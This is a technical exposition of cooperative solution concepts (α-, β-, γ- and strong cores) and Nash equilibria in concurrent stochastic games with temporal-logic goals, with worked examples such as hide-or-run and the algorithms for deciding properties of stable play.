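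Each side can answer any fixed strategy of the other, so neither is an α coalition. No other coalition is an α coalition either, because k or l alone can do no more than both together, and j cannot win when either of them does. Every profile is therefore in the α-core. The β-core is empty, because in every profile either j loses or k and l both lose, and the losing side can answer the other's strategy. This holds even though all players may randomise and remember everything.

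### Hide or run: the effect of limited memory

Two players are enough to separate α from β if their memory is finite. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes a game in which a runner hides behind a hill and a thrower holds a single snowball. In each round, both choose at the same time.

| | Thrower throws | Thrower waits |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | Runner gets home | The round repeats |
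| Runner runs | Runner loses | Runner gets home |

The runner's goal is F home, and the thrower's is G ¬home. While the game lasts, the history contains only the number of rounds, so a strategy is a list of probabilities. Let r(k) and t(k) be the probabilities that the runner runs and the thrower throws in round k, if the game is still going on.

The runner has no strategy that gets home with probability 1 against every thrower. Two memoryless throwers are enough to prove this, one who never throws and one who throws with probability 1/2 in every round. Against the first, a runner who always hides never gets home, so there must be a first round k where r(k) is positive. Against the second, the game reaches round k with probability 2^(−(k−1)), and the snowball then hits the runner with probability r(k)/2, so the runner fails with positive probability. The runner can get home with probability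 arbitrarily close to 1 by running with a small probability in every round, but that helps only players who care about the probability itself.

So the runner is not an α coalition. However, if the thrower has only finite memory, the runner has a winning answer to each of the thrower's strategies:

- If t(k) = 0 for some k, the runner hides until round k and then runs. Either the thrower wastes the snowball earlier, or the runner gets home in round k.
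- If t(k) is never 0, the runner always hides. A finite machine has a smallest probability of throwing, t > 0, so the snowball stays unused for m rounds with probability at most (1 − t)^m. The thrower therefore almost surely throws, and the runner gets home.

The runner needs only finite memory for these answers, so if all players are restricted to finite memory, the runner is a β coalition but not an α coalition. For example, the profile in which the runner always hides and the thrower always waits is in the α-core but not in the β-core.

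A thrower with infinite memory can stop the runner by throwing in round k with probability 1 − 2^(−1/2^k). These probabilities are about 0.29, 0.16 and 0.08 in the first three rounds and then roughly halve each time. The probability of waiting in all rounds is the product of the numbers 2^(−1/2^k), which is

2^(−(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …)) = 2^(−1) = 1/2.

If the runner always hides, there is a probability of 1/2 that the thrower never throws, so the runner gets home with probability only 1/2. Otherwise, let k be the first round with r(k) > 0. Play reaches round k with probability at least 1/2, and the snowball then hits with probability r(k) · t(k) > 0. In both cases the runner gets home with probability below 1. With unlimited memory, the runner is therefore not a β coalition, and the profile of hiding and waiting is in both cores.

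This thrower has to count the rounds, since the probabilities must shrink without reaching 0. But the conclusion depends on what counts as finite memory. A thrower could instead privately toss a coin before the game and remember only that one bit, never throwing after heads and throwing with probability 1/2 in every round after tails. A runner who always hides then fails with probability 1/2, and a runner who may run at some point risks a hit, so no runner strategy wins almost surely.

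To someone who doesn't know how the coin landed, this thrower throws in round k with probability 1/(2^k + 2) (1/4, 1/6, 1/10 and so on), as long as the snowball is unused. The strategy is therefore equivalent to one that counts rounds. The finite machines used here update their memory only from the game state, so they cannot store a private coin toss. If they could, the thrower could stop the runner with finite memory.

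Stan and colleagues allow general strategies when they compute the core because determinacy fails under finite memory. In some games, the player with the positive goal also needs infinite memory. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2024) mentions a repeated version of hide-or-run in which finite memory is not enough for the runner. Suppose play restarts with a new snowball after each safe return, and the runner wants to get home infinitely often. A runner with a finite machine has a smallest positive probability of running. A thrower who knows the machine can wait for a round in which the runner may run, and throw then. If such rounds keep coming, the snowball almost surely hits eventually, and if they stop, the runner stays behind the hill forever.

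### Outsiders who act in their own interest

Both the α-core and the β-core assume that outsiders will accept any loss to hurt the coalition. Chander objects that this makes the cores too large. In a market with two firms, each can push the other's profit down to zero, so both cores contain every split of the highest joint profit that leaves neither firm with a loss.

In Chander's γ-core, each outsider plays its own best response, while the coalition plays its best joint response to all of them. The result is a Nash equilibrium in which the coalition counts as one player. The β test measures what the coalition can get against the outsiders' harshest strategy, and the γ test measures what it gets against their strategy in this equilibrium. The coalition therefore never gets less under the γ test, so more deviations succeed and the γ-core is the smallest of the three. Chander's *The core of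 a strategic game* (2019) proves this for strategic games in general.

This definition is hard to apply to win-or-lose goals, because an outsider who cannot win is indifferent between all replies. In a simultaneous game from Gutierrez and colleagues, each player chooses a or b once. Player 1 wins under (a, a), player 2 wins under (a, b), and nobody wins if player 1 chooses b. If player 2 leaves (a, a) by switching to b, player 1 loses either way, so a and b are both best responses. But player 2 wins only if player 1 stays with a.

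When there are several equilibria, Chander takes the one that is best for the coalition. Player 2 then expects to win, and the γ-core contains only (a, b). If player 2 deviated only when it would win in every equilibrium, all four profiles would be stable. The γ-core also relies on the existence of an equilibrium between the coalition and the outsiders, which nobody has proved for all games with almost-sure goals. Gutierrez and colleagues consider the β-core and the γ-core less natural than the α-core and leave them for future work.

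They propose a "strong core" instead, in which outsiders can punish a deviation only if nobody who was winning has to give up their win. A coalition C can successfully leave a profile σ by switching to τ if three conditions hold:

1. All members of C lose under σ.
2. All members of C win if the others keep their strategies from σ.
3. All members of C also win against every other reply under which all the winners of σ still win.

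The strong core consists of the profiles from which no coalition can deviate in this way. A deviation that works against every reply meets the second and third conditions, so the strong core is contained in the α-core. The strong core contains every strong Nash equilibrium, because no coalition's deviation from such an equilibrium meets the second condition.

In the game with a and b, the profile (a, a) is in the α-core only because player 1 could answer b with b. This reply doesn't count for the strong core, because player 1 wins under (a, a) but not under (b, b). Player 2 can therefore deviate to b, so (a, a) is not in the strong core.

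Gutierrez and colleagues call player 1's threat not credible, but carrying it out would leave player 1 no worse off, because player 1 has already lost once player 2 switches to b. The third condition compares the reply with the original profile, but at that point only the differences between the available replies matter to player 1.

The strong core can also contain profiles that are not Nash equilibria, such as (b, a). Nobody wins under (b, a), and player 1 could win by switching to a, so it is not a Nash equilibrium. But because there are no winners to protect, player 2 may make any reply, including switching to b, which would leave player 1 without a win. So (b, a) is in the strong core.

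The condition makes more sense when punishing a deviation would make the punisher lose. In the earlier game, player 1 opens or shuts a gate, and player 2 can then take a prize or leave it. Suppose player 1 now wants to reach the room behind the gate. The profile in which player 1 opens the gate and player 2 leaves the prize is still in the α-core, but only because player 1 could shut the gate. Shutting it would now make player 1 lose, so the threat doesn't count in the strong core, and player 2 can successfully deviate. With player 1's original goal, "true", player 1 wins even after shutting the gate, so the profile stays in the strong core.

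### A strong core that is empty

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the strong core is never empty in games with two or three players. With two players, if some profile makes both win, nobody wants to leave it. If no profile makes anyone win, nobody can gain by leaving. Otherwise, take a profile with exactly one winner, say player 1, and suppose it is not in the strong core. Then player 2 has a deviation that wins against player 1's current strategy, and against any reply under which player 1 still wins. Since the two cannot both win, there is no such reply, so player 1 cannot win against player 2's new strategy. The new profile, in which player 2 wins, is therefore in the strong core.

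The proof for three players covers many sequences of deviations. In each case, a later deviation is a credible punishment for an earlier one, which contradicts the assumption that the earlier one succeeded.

With four players, the strong core can be empty. Gutierrez and colleagues found an example by computer search through small games, which they suggest may be why it looks unintuitive. Each player chooses 0 or 1 once, and exactly two players win in each outcome. In the table below, 0111 means that player 1 chooses 0 and the others choose 1.

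| Winners | Choices that lead there | Successful deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0000, 0001, 0100, 1100 | Player 3 chooses 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0010, 0011, 0110 | Players 2 and 4 both choose 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0101, 1101, 1111 | Player 2 chooses 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1001, 1010, 1011, 1110 | Player 1 chooses 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0111 | Player 1 chooses 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1000 | Player 1 chooses 0 |

A row is correct if the deviating players win when the others don't react and no reply lets both original winners win again. For example, if player 3 switches to 1 in 0000, the result is 0010, and player 3 wins. No reply lets players 1 and 2 both win again, because they win together only if player 3 chooses 0. The other five rows work the same way, so each of the sixteen profiles has a coalition that can leave it.

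The ordinary core of this game contains all sixteen profiles, because no coalition can guarantee that all its members win. Player 1 can win against every combination of the others' choices by choosing 1 if they all choose 1 and 0 otherwise. No coalition among the other three can do the same, so the β-core lies in between and consists of the ten profiles in which player 1 wins.

The table counts the pure profiles in each set for three games.

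| Game | All profiles | α-core | β-core | Strong core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Game with a and b | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Four-player game | 16 | 16 | 10 | 0 |

In matching pennies, the strong core contains all four profiles because the original winner can always win again by turning over their own coin. The first two rows show that neither the β-core nor the strong core always contains the other.

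The four-player example works only with pure strategies. If all four players toss fair coins, no player wins almost surely. To leave this profile, a coalition would have to win against every combination of the others' choices. No coalition can do this, so the profile is in the strong core. More generally, the switching procedure for games that end after a fixed number of rounds always finds a strong Nash equilibrium, which belongs to the strong core.

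## What randomness and probability targets change

The strong core of the four-player game becomes nonempty when each player flips a separate fair coin. Separate coins may not be enough for allies, because two players who want to act alike and stay unpredictable to an outsider need a single coin that both of them see and the outsider doesn't.

### One coin or two

In every round of the following game, players 1 and 2 each choose the letter a or b, and player 3 guesses a letter at the same time.

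| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose different letters | Guesses either letter | The game ends and players 1 and 2 lose |
| Choose the same letter | Guesses that letter | The round repeats |
| Choose the same letter | Guesses the other letter | The game ends and players 1 and 2 win |

Players 1 and 2 have the goal F win, and player 3 has the goal G ¬win.

Suppose that before each round players 1 and 2 toss a fair coin that player 3 cannot see, and both choose a after heads and b after tails. Their letters always agree, and player 3 guesses wrong with probability 1/2 in each round. The probability that the game is still going after m rounds is 2^(−m), so players 1 and 2 win almost surely.

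If players 1 and 2 randomise separately, they cannot guarantee a win. While the game goes on, the history records only the number of rounds played, so each strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each round. If the two players are certain to agree in every round, neither ever randomises, so player 3 can guess the right letter every time and the game never ends. Otherwise there is a first round in which they might disagree. Player 3 can guess correctly in every earlier round, so play is certain to reach that round, and players 1 and 2 lose there with positive probability.

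They cannot even guarantee a chance above 1/3. Let x and y be the probabilities with which they choose a in some round, so that both choose a with probability P = xy and both choose b with probability Q = (1 − x)(1 − y). Since √(xy) is at most (x + y)/2, and √((1 − x)(1 − y)) is at most 1 − (x + y)/2, we have √P + √Q ≤ 1. Player 3 guesses the letter on which they are likelier to agree, say a. Players 1 and 2 then win in this round with probability Q, and the game ends with probability

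1 − P ≥ 1 − (1 − √Q)² = √Q · (2 − √Q).

Given that the game ends in this round, they therefore win with probability at most √Q/(2 − √Q), which is at most 1/3 because √Q is at most 1/2. They can reach 1/3 by tossing separate fair coins, since each round then brings a win with probability 1/4 and a loss with probability 1/2.

The core depends on whether the players have separate coins or a shared one. Players 1 and 2 form the only coalition that could be fulfilled. With separate coins, this coalition is not fulfilled, so every profile is in the core, including the one in which all three players choose a forever. With a shared coin, it is fulfilled, and the core consists of the profiles under which F win holds almost surely.

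### What the definitions say and what the algorithms compute

Under the definitions of Gutierrez and colleagues (2021), the members of a coalition randomize independently. But to test whether a coalition is fulfilled, they merge its members into one player, as they do with the opponents of a deviator, which lets the members correlate their random choices. In the game with letters, their algorithm would report that F win holds in every core profile, although it fails in some under their definitions.

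Stan and colleagues have the same mismatch within one paper. They remark that two separate strategies cannot play aa half the time and bb half the time without ever playing ab or ba. But in their example with the attacker, the sender and the receiver secure their goals by playing aa and bb uniformly at random.

Merging players is harmless in other parts of the test. A randomised joint strategy amounts to drawing a pure joint strategy at random before play begins. If some goals hold almost surely under the mixture, they also hold almost surely under nearly every pure strategy in it, and a pure joint strategy needs no coin, because each player simply plays their own part. This has two consequences:

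- The outsiders gain nothing from a shared coin when they reply to a fixed coalition strategy. If a mixture of replies makes the coalition fail with positive probability, so does one of the pure replies in it.
- The core stays non-empty if coalitions may share coins. The switching procedure then ends with a profile that may use shared coins, but some pure profile has at least the same winners, so it is also in the core. In the game with letters, players 1 and 2 can choose a while player 3 guesses b.

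Shared randomness seems to suit the core better, since players who can commit to a joint strategy can presumably also agree on a common random source. Independent randomization suits Nash equilibrium. Stan and colleagues note that the players who must deter a deviator there don't act as a coalition, which limits what they can do.

The shared coin is still a demanding assumption, because one secret agreed before the game is not enough. Suppose players 1 and 2 share 20 random bits and use them to generate an endless list of letters. Player 3 can pick one of the 2^20 possible secrets and guess the letters it generates. With probability about one in a million, player 3 picks the right secret and the game never ends. To win with probability 1, players 1 and 2 therefore need fresh secret coin tosses for as long as play lasts.

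### Goals that need only a chance of success

A player with the goal NZ(φ) wins if φ has positive probability. Such players arise naturally as the opponents of players with almost-sure goals. For example, in hide-or-run, a thrower who wants the runner to fail with positive probability has the goal NZ(G ¬home).

If every member of a coalition has an almost-sure goal, the coalition can combine these goals into one, because satisfying each with probability 1 is equivalent to satisfying their conjunction with probability 1. Goals that need only nonzero probability (NZ) can't be combined this way. In a fair coin toss, for example, heads and tails each have positive probability, but the coin cannot land on both sides.

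Gutierrez and colleagues state that their results for almost-sure goals also cover NZ goals, but their test for fulfilled coalitions merges the members' goals into one formula, which can give the wrong answer for NZ goals. Suppose two players each choose "in" or "out". If both choose "in", a fair coin sends play to the state "heads" or the state "tails", where it stays. Otherwise play moves to a dead end. Player 1 has the goal NZ(F heads) and player 2 has the goal NZ(F tails). Both achieve their goals if both choose "in", so they are a fulfilled coalition, and the profile in which both choose "out" is not in the core. The coalition can never achieve the merged goal NZ(F heads and F tails), so a test that used it would wrongly put this profile in the core.

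A coalition with NZ goals therefore plays a game with several objectives at once. In *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) study such games for two players who take turns and have "eventually" and "always" goals. They examine which of these games are determined and how hard it is to find the winner.

| Winning condition for player 1 | Determined? | Deciding who wins |
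|---|---|---|
| AS and NZ goals joined by "and" | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Only AS goals, or only NZ goals, joined by "and" and "or" | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| AS and NZ goals joined by "and" and "or" | no | NEXPTIME-hard |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. NEXPTIME contains those whose solutions it can check in exponential time. The core needs only the conditions in the first row, because a coalition succeeds if every member wins, which joins the members' goals with "and". Conditions with "or" arise when engineers verify that a component behaves as specified if its surroundings do.

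If all the goals are NZ goals, a player can secure them all together exactly when they can secure each one separately, as Graf and colleagues prove. The player has m winning strategies, one for each goal, and draws one at random before play starts, so each goal has a positive probability. Members of a coalition can draw independently. If there are c members, they all draw the strategy for a given goal with probability m^(−c), which is small but positive.

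When one player has an AS goal, separate coins may not satisfy every player's goal even when a shared coin can. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose a or b once. If both choose a, play moves to A, and if both choose b, it moves to B. If they differ, there is a crash. Player 1 has the goal NZ(F A), player 2 has the goal NZ(F B), and player 3, who has no choices, has the goal AS(G ¬crash). With a shared coin, all three players can win. With separate coins, players 1 and 2 must both randomise to give both A and B positive probability, so a crash also has positive probability.

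To handle one NZ goal of the form "eventually" alongside several AS goals of that form, Graf and colleagues first restrict the game to the states from which player 1 can still secure all the AS goals. They then let player 1 control the chance moves as well. Play reaches the target with positive probability if some finite sequence of chance outcomes leads there, so player 1 can secure the NZ goal if and only if they can force it in this new game without chance. Once play reaches the target, or a chance move differs from the one player 1 would have chosen, player 1 returns to securing the AS goals.

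Stan and colleagues, by contrast, write that games with such combined goals are generally not determined. Their players move at the same time, and that is enough to make a difference. Suppose a coalition wants AS(G ¬crash) and NZ(F prize) in this one-round game against an outsider:

| | Outsider plays u | Outsider plays v |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition plays x | Nothing | Prize |
| Coalition plays y | Prize | Crash |

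The coalition has no winning strategy. If it plays x for certain, the outsider replies with u and there is no prize. If it plays y with positive probability, the outsider replies with v and a crash is possible. The outsider has no winning strategy either. If the outsider plays u for certain, the coalition replies with y. If the outsider plays v with positive probability, the coalition replies with x. In both cases the prize has positive probability and there is no crash.

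So the coalition has the β property but not the α property, although it controls its moves perfectly and no player needs memory. This can't happen with almost-sure goals alone if both sides have shared coins and unlimited memory. Stan and colleagues show that an algorithm can still find the states from which a coalition with such combined goals can guarantee success, even in their games with infinitely many states.

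### Hide-or-run when players want the highest chance

Players with AS or NZ goals ignore most differences in probability. If each player instead wants to maximize the probability of their goal, a natural version of the core lets a coalition deviate when it has a joint strategy that, against every reply, gives each member a strictly higher probability than the original profile does.

Under this definition, hide-or-run has an empty core. The runner gets home unless the snowball hits them or both players wait forever. If the runner gets home with probability p, the thrower succeeds with probability 1 − p.

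The runner can guarantee any chance of winning below 1 by running with a small probability ε in every round. The game then almost surely ends. If the thrower throws with probability t in some round, the snowball hits with probability εt, while the game ends in that round with probability at least t. So the runner is hit with probability at most ε, whichever round the game ends in.

- If p is below 1, the runner can deviate by choosing ε smaller than 1 − p. They then get home with probability at least 1 − ε, which is above p whatever the thrower does.
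- If p is 1, the thrower can deviate to the round-counting strategy from the previous section. Every runner fails against it with positive probability, so the thrower does better than 0 against every reply.

The game has no Nash equilibrium either. If p is below 1, the runner can improve in the same way. If p is 1, the thrower can improve, because no strategy gets the runner home with probability 1 against every thrower strategy.

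So probability-maximising players do not always have an equilibrium, at least if some goals may have the form "never". The example does not show whether one always exists when every player wants to reach something. If the thrower's goal were F hit, the profile in which the runner always hides and the thrower throws at once would be an equilibrium, since the thrower could never hit a runner who stays behind the hill.

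In the second case, the thrower's deviation raises the thrower's chance above 0 against each reply, but the runner can push that chance as close to 0 as they like by running with a tiny probability. Suppose a deviation must instead guarantee every member of the coalition a gain of at least some δ > 0 against all replies. The thrower can never guarantee such a gain. If any positive δ will do, the core consists of the profiles in which the runner gets home with probability 1. If δ is fixed in advance, it consists of those in which the runner gets home with probability at least 1 − δ.

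Limiting memory has a similar effect. If both players use the finite machines described earlier, then for every thrower strategy the runner has a strategy that gets home with probability 1. The thrower therefore cannot guarantee more than 0, and every profile with p = 1 is in the core even under the strict definition. There is still no Nash equilibrium, because both of the deviations that rule one out need only finite memory.

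### An empty core that a margin cannot repair

A margin does not help in every game. Suppose each of three players points at one of the other two. If two players point at each other, play moves to their room, where the lower-numbered player chooses which of them gets a prize. Otherwise nobody gets a prize. Each player wants to maximise their own probability of getting the prize.

The three probabilities add up to at most 1, so under any profile there are two players whose probabilities total at most 2/3. These two can deviate by pointing at each other. The one who gives the prize then randomises so that each of them gains at least 1/6, and the third player cannot interfere. The core is therefore empty even if a deviation must guarantee each deviating player a gain of at least 1/6.

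With almost-sure goals, the same game has a core profile in which players 1 and 2 point at each other and player 1 keeps the prize. Players 2 and 3 lose, but neither can win alone and they can't both be certain of the prize. Splitting the probability of getting it would give each of them a chance, but both would still lose under almost-sure goals.

### Equilibria that no algorithm can find

Hyland and colleagues study pure-strategy Nash equilibria in games where players maximise the probability of achieving their LTL goals. They prove that no algorithm can decide for every game whether some equilibrium satisfies a given formula almost surely, even if there are only three players and they take turns. Such turn-based games always have an equilibrium, so the difficulty is in determining whether one satisfies the formula almost surely.

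The proof turns a two-counter machine, a simple model of a computer that stores two whole numbers, into a game. One player simulates the machine and wants it never to halt. At each stage, the other two players can either continue or leave. In an equilibrium in which the simulating player almost surely wins, the other two players' chances of winning if they continue must be exactly 1/2 and 1/6. They have these chances only if the simulating player repeats certain loops as many times as the counters require. Such an equilibrium therefore exists if and only if the machine runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

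The construction stores numbers as exact probabilities. This would not work with almost-sure goals, because players with such goals ignore a change from 1/2 to 0.49. Hyland and colleagues also show that the question becomes decidable if strategies must be memoryless or have a memory bound given in advance. An algorithm can check whether a given profile of finite-memory strategies is an equilibrium.

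### Long-run averages and the geometry of the core

Graded payoffs can make the core empty even in games without chance. *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games (Full Version)* (Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies such games, in which each state gives every player a reward and a player's payoff is the long-run average reward per round. Strategies are pure and use finite memory.

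In one example, two players can visit a state that rewards player 1 or a state that rewards player 2, but only if they agree on the direction. Each visit takes two rounds, including the return to the middle. There is a Nash equilibrium in which they always disagree and get 0. It is not in the core, because they can agree to alternate between the two states, which gives each of them an average of 1/4 per round.

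Another example has the same payoffs as the earlier game with the states R, B and Y. The core of that earlier game is empty because each pair of players can force one of the outcomes (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Its emptiness also follows from a list of conditions on the payoffs x1, x2 and x3 under a profile. A pair has no reason to deviate if at least one of its members already gets what the pair could guarantee that member.

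| Pair | Payoffs it can guarantee | No deviation if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | x1 ≥ 2 or x2 ≥ 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 and 1 | x2 ≥ 2 or x3 ≥ 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | x1 ≥ 1 or x3 ≥ 2 |

Each of the three outcomes fails one of these conditions. If the rewards in the first state are changed to (1, 1, 1), the players can meet all three conditions by staying there forever.

In general, the payoffs that a coalition can guarantee form a region made up of finitely many polyhedra. A profile is safe from the coalition if, for each polyhedron, its payoffs lie on or beyond at least one face. The core is non-empty if and only if we can choose one face from every polyhedron of every coalition so that all players together can reach a payoff vector that lies on or beyond every chosen face. In the modified example, the chosen faces for the three pairs are x2 ≥ 1, x3 ≥ 1 and x1 ≥ 1, and the only reachable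 vector that satisfies all three is (1, 1, 1).

The test for win-or-lose goals, that every fulfilled coalition has a winner, is a special case. If winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, a fulfilled coalition can guarantee 1 to every member, so a profile is safe from it exactly when at least one member already has 1.

Randomization can replace the extra outcome (1, 1, 1). In the version with R, B and Y, two of the eight combinations of H and T lead to each of these states, and two leave play in the first state. If all three players toss fair coins each round, play almost surely leaves the first state and reaches each final state with probability 1/3. Player 1's expected payoff is then (2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1, and the other players' is the same.

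This profile is in the core if players compare expected payoffs, because no coalition can guarantee each of its members more than 1. Players 1 and 2 cannot guarantee player 2 more than 1, since player 3 can always choose T, which keeps play from reaching B, the only state that gives player 2 more than 1. Players 2 and 3 fail because player 1 can hold player 3 to 1 by always choosing H, and players 1 and 3 fail because player 2 can hold player 1 to 1 by always choosing T. No single player can guarantee more than 1, since the other two can force a state that gives that player 0. The three players cannot all get more than 1, since the payoffs in each state add up to at most 3. So the core of this game is empty only if players are restricted to pure strategies.

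If the players could also pay one another, the core would be empty again, with or without coin flips. Each pair can secure a total of 3 and share it as they like, and all three players together also get at most 3. However the three divide it, some pair gets at most 2 and does better by leaving. In cooperative game theory, a game with such payments has a nonempty core exactly when it is balanced. Suppose each coalition has a nonnegative weight, and the weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1. The game is balanced if, for all such weights, the weighted total of what the coalitions can secure is at most what everyone can secure together. This game is not balanced, because a weight of 1/2 on each pair gives a weighted total of 4.5, which is more than 3.

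*Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026), a survey, gives a test for whether the core is non-empty when coalitions divide random payoffs and players judge a payoff by a quantile, such as the amount it exceeds nine times out of ten. The core is non-empty exactly when the game is balanced. This is the closest known result for players who care about degrees of success under uncertainty, but it does not apply to temporal-logic goals, because a player cannot transfer part of the probability that their formula holds.

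## Deciding which properties hold in stable play

The undecidability proof for players who maximise probabilities does not apply to players with almost-sure goals. For these players, an algorithm can answer many questions about stable play, although the worst case takes an enormous amount of computation.

### Some stable profile, or every one

Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) define four questions about a game and an LTL formula φ:

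- E-Nash: does φ hold almost surely under some Nash equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does φ hold almost surely under every Nash equilibrium?
- E-Core: does φ hold almost surely under some core profile?
- A-Core: does φ hold almost surely under every core profile?

The answers for the sender and the receiver, with three blocks to deliver, are:

| Question | F done | G ¬done | X X X done |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Nash | yes | yes | no |
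| A-Nash | no | no | no |
| E-Core | yes | no | no |
| A-Core | yes | no | no |

The last formula requires all three blocks to be through after three rounds. Its probability is at most 0.729, so it never holds almost surely.

Answering an "every" question means searching for a stable profile under which φ fails with positive probability. Searching for one that satisfies ¬φ almost surely is not enough. For example, if a game consists of one coin toss and no player has a choice, there is only one profile, and neither F heads nor ¬F heads holds almost surely under it.

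If a game has no equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is "yes" for every formula, even a contradictory one. A user can check for this by asking E-Nash with φ = "true", which holds if and only if an equilibrium exists. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* describes the same problem in a related setting, where a leader commits to a strategy and the question is whether every rational response leads to a good outcome. In some games with long-run average payoffs, there is no subgame-perfect response, and the definition then counts the leader's strategy as good. The core is never empty, so a "yes" to A-Core implies a "yes" to E-Core.

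### Turning goals into priorities

An algorithm cannot examine infinite plays one by one, so it needs a finite record of how each goal is progressing. A deterministic parity automaton keeps this record in finitely many memory states, which it updates as it reads the labels of the play, one game state at a time. Each memory state has a number called its priority, and the play satisfies the goal if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

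Small automata suffice for typical goals:

| Formula | Memory states and their priorities |
|---|---|
| F done | "not yet": 1; "has happened", which is permanent: 2 |
| G ¬crash | "no crash so far": 2; "crashed", which is permanent: 1 |
| F G t | "t is true now": 2; "t is false now": 1 |
| G(sent → F received) | "nothing outstanding": 2; "waiting for a message": 3 |

In the last row, if every message eventually arrives, play keeps returning to "nothing outstanding", so the smallest recurring priority is 2. If a message never arrives, the automaton gets stuck at priority 3.

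The product game combines the original game with one automaton for each player's goal and one for φ. Each of its states consists of a game state and the current state of every automaton. The actions and probabilities are the same as in the original game, and the automata update their states as play proceeds. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

For the sender and the receiver with φ = F done, the product has 4 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 32 states, but play can reach only five of them. The three automata track the same formula, so they are always in the same state. They stay at "not yet" while zero, one or two blocks have arrived, and they change state one round after the third block arrives.

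### The search for an equilibrium

To answer E-Nash, Gutierrez and colleagues build the product game and then take the following steps:

1. Choose a set W of players who are supposed to win. All the others are supposed to lose.
2. For each loser j, compute Pun(j), the states in which the other players can keep j from winning.
3. Delete every state that lies outside Pun(j) for some loser j. Also delete every joint action from which some loser j, by changing only their own action, could end up outside Pun(j) with positive probability.
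4. Treat all the players as one controller who chooses the joint actions. Check whether this controller can satisfy φ and the goals of W almost surely in the part of the game that is left.
5. If so, answer "yes". If not, try another set W, and answer "no" once all 2^n sets have failed.

Step 4 is a problem about a Markov decision process, in which a single controller faces chance. For some sets of states, the controller can keep play inside the set forever and visit every state in it infinitely often. Such a set is good if its smallest priority is even for φ and for the goal of every player in W. The check succeeds exactly when the controller can reach one of the good sets with probability 1.

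For A-Nash, the controller in step 4 must make φ fail with positive probability while still satisfying the goals of W. If the search succeeds, the answer to A-Nash is "no".

Consider A-Nash for F done. If W contains the sender or the receiver, the controller would have to deliver the data almost surely and also fail to deliver them with positive probability, which is impossible. So W must be empty, and both players are supposed to lose. Each can punish the other by idling as long as the third block has not arrived, so the algorithm deletes state 3 and keeps states 0, 1 and 2. No joint action in state 0 or 1 can lead directly to state 3, so all of those remain. In state 2, the algorithm checks four joint actions:

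| Sender | Receiver | Who could reach state 3 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| communicates | communicates | play already can | no |
| communicates | idles | the receiver, by communicating | no |
| idles | communicates | the sender, by communicating | no |
| idles | idles | nobody alone | yes |

In what remains, the controller can idle forever and the data never arrive. This is a counterexample, so the answer to A-Nash is "no". For E-Nash, the algorithm can choose W to contain both players. With no losers, it deletes nothing, and the controller delivers the data by always communicating.

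### Equilibria that the search misses

Step 3 applies the punishing-secure condition, which is too strong for some games with chance, so it can delete too much.

Suppose the sender and the receiver have one block and one attempt. If both communicate, the block arrives with probability 0.9, and otherwise play moves to a dead end. Neither player can win almost surely, so every profile is a Nash equilibrium. But the algorithm keeps only the joint action in which both idle, because each of the other three could lead to delivery, directly or after one player switches. It would therefore wrongly report that G ¬done holds almost surely in every equilibrium, even though the block arrives with probability 0.9 in the equilibrium where both communicate.

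Step 2 has the opposite weakness: it can overstate Pun(j), because it merges j's opponents and so gives them a shared coin.

Stan and colleagues expect that a method for Nash equilibria in games with chance will need more than this, partly because the condition that no deviation succeeds leads to complicated combinations of goals. They conjecture that a general method must reduce the problem to two-player games in which the players still move simultaneously, and that it may have to use strategies that count rounds.

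### The search for a core profile

The core is easier to search because whether a coalition is fulfilled does not depend on the profile it leaves. E-Core has this procedure:

1. For each of the 2^n − 1 coalitions, merge its members into one player and everyone else into an opponent. Check whether the coalition can satisfy all its members' goals almost surely, whatever the opponent does. If so, it is fulfilled.
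2. Choose a set W of winners such that no fulfilled coalition lies entirely outside W.
3. Treat all players as one controller, and check whether this controller can satisfy φ and the goals of W almost surely while everyone else loses.
4. If so, answer "yes". If this fails for every W, answer "no".

The procedure for A-Core, like the one for Nash, replaces φ with the condition that φ fails with positive probability, then reverses the answer. In step 1, the members of a coalition can use shared randomness.

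Step 3 need not require everyone else to lose, because extra winners cannot take a profile out of the core. It is also enough to try the smallest suitable sets W, because a controller that can satisfy a larger set can satisfy any of its subsets.

The only fulfilled coalition in this game is the sender and receiver together, since either can stop the other by idling. So the smallest choices for W are the sender alone and the receiver alone. A counterexample to "every core profile delivers the data" would have to satisfy F done almost surely, because one of them wins, and also violate it with positive probability. This is impossible, so the answer to A-Core is "yes".

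The same reasoning works for the four-player game in which players 1 and 2 can enter a room where players 3 and 4 play matching pennies. Of the fifteen coalitions, only the one made up of players 1 and 2 is fulfilled. In every core profile, at least one of them wins, and neither wins unless play reaches the room, so play reaches the room almost surely. The answer to A-Nash for the same property is "no", because there are equilibria in which players 1 and 2 both stay outside.

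### Checking a profile that someone proposes

If every strategy in a given profile has finite memory, an algorithm can check whether the profile is a Nash equilibrium. It first builds the Markov chain that the profile induces and finds which players lose. For each loser, it then fixes the other players' strategies, which leaves a game with one decision-maker, and checks whether the loser could win almost surely by switching strategy.

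For example, suppose the sender always communicates and the receiver communicates only in odd rounds. Three blocks in a row never get through, so both lose. The sender cannot change this, because the receiver idles in even rounds. But the receiver can win by always communicating, so this strategy profile is not an equilibrium.

To check whether a profile is in the core, the algorithm finds the losers in the same way and then tests every coalition of losers, as in step 1 of the core procedure.

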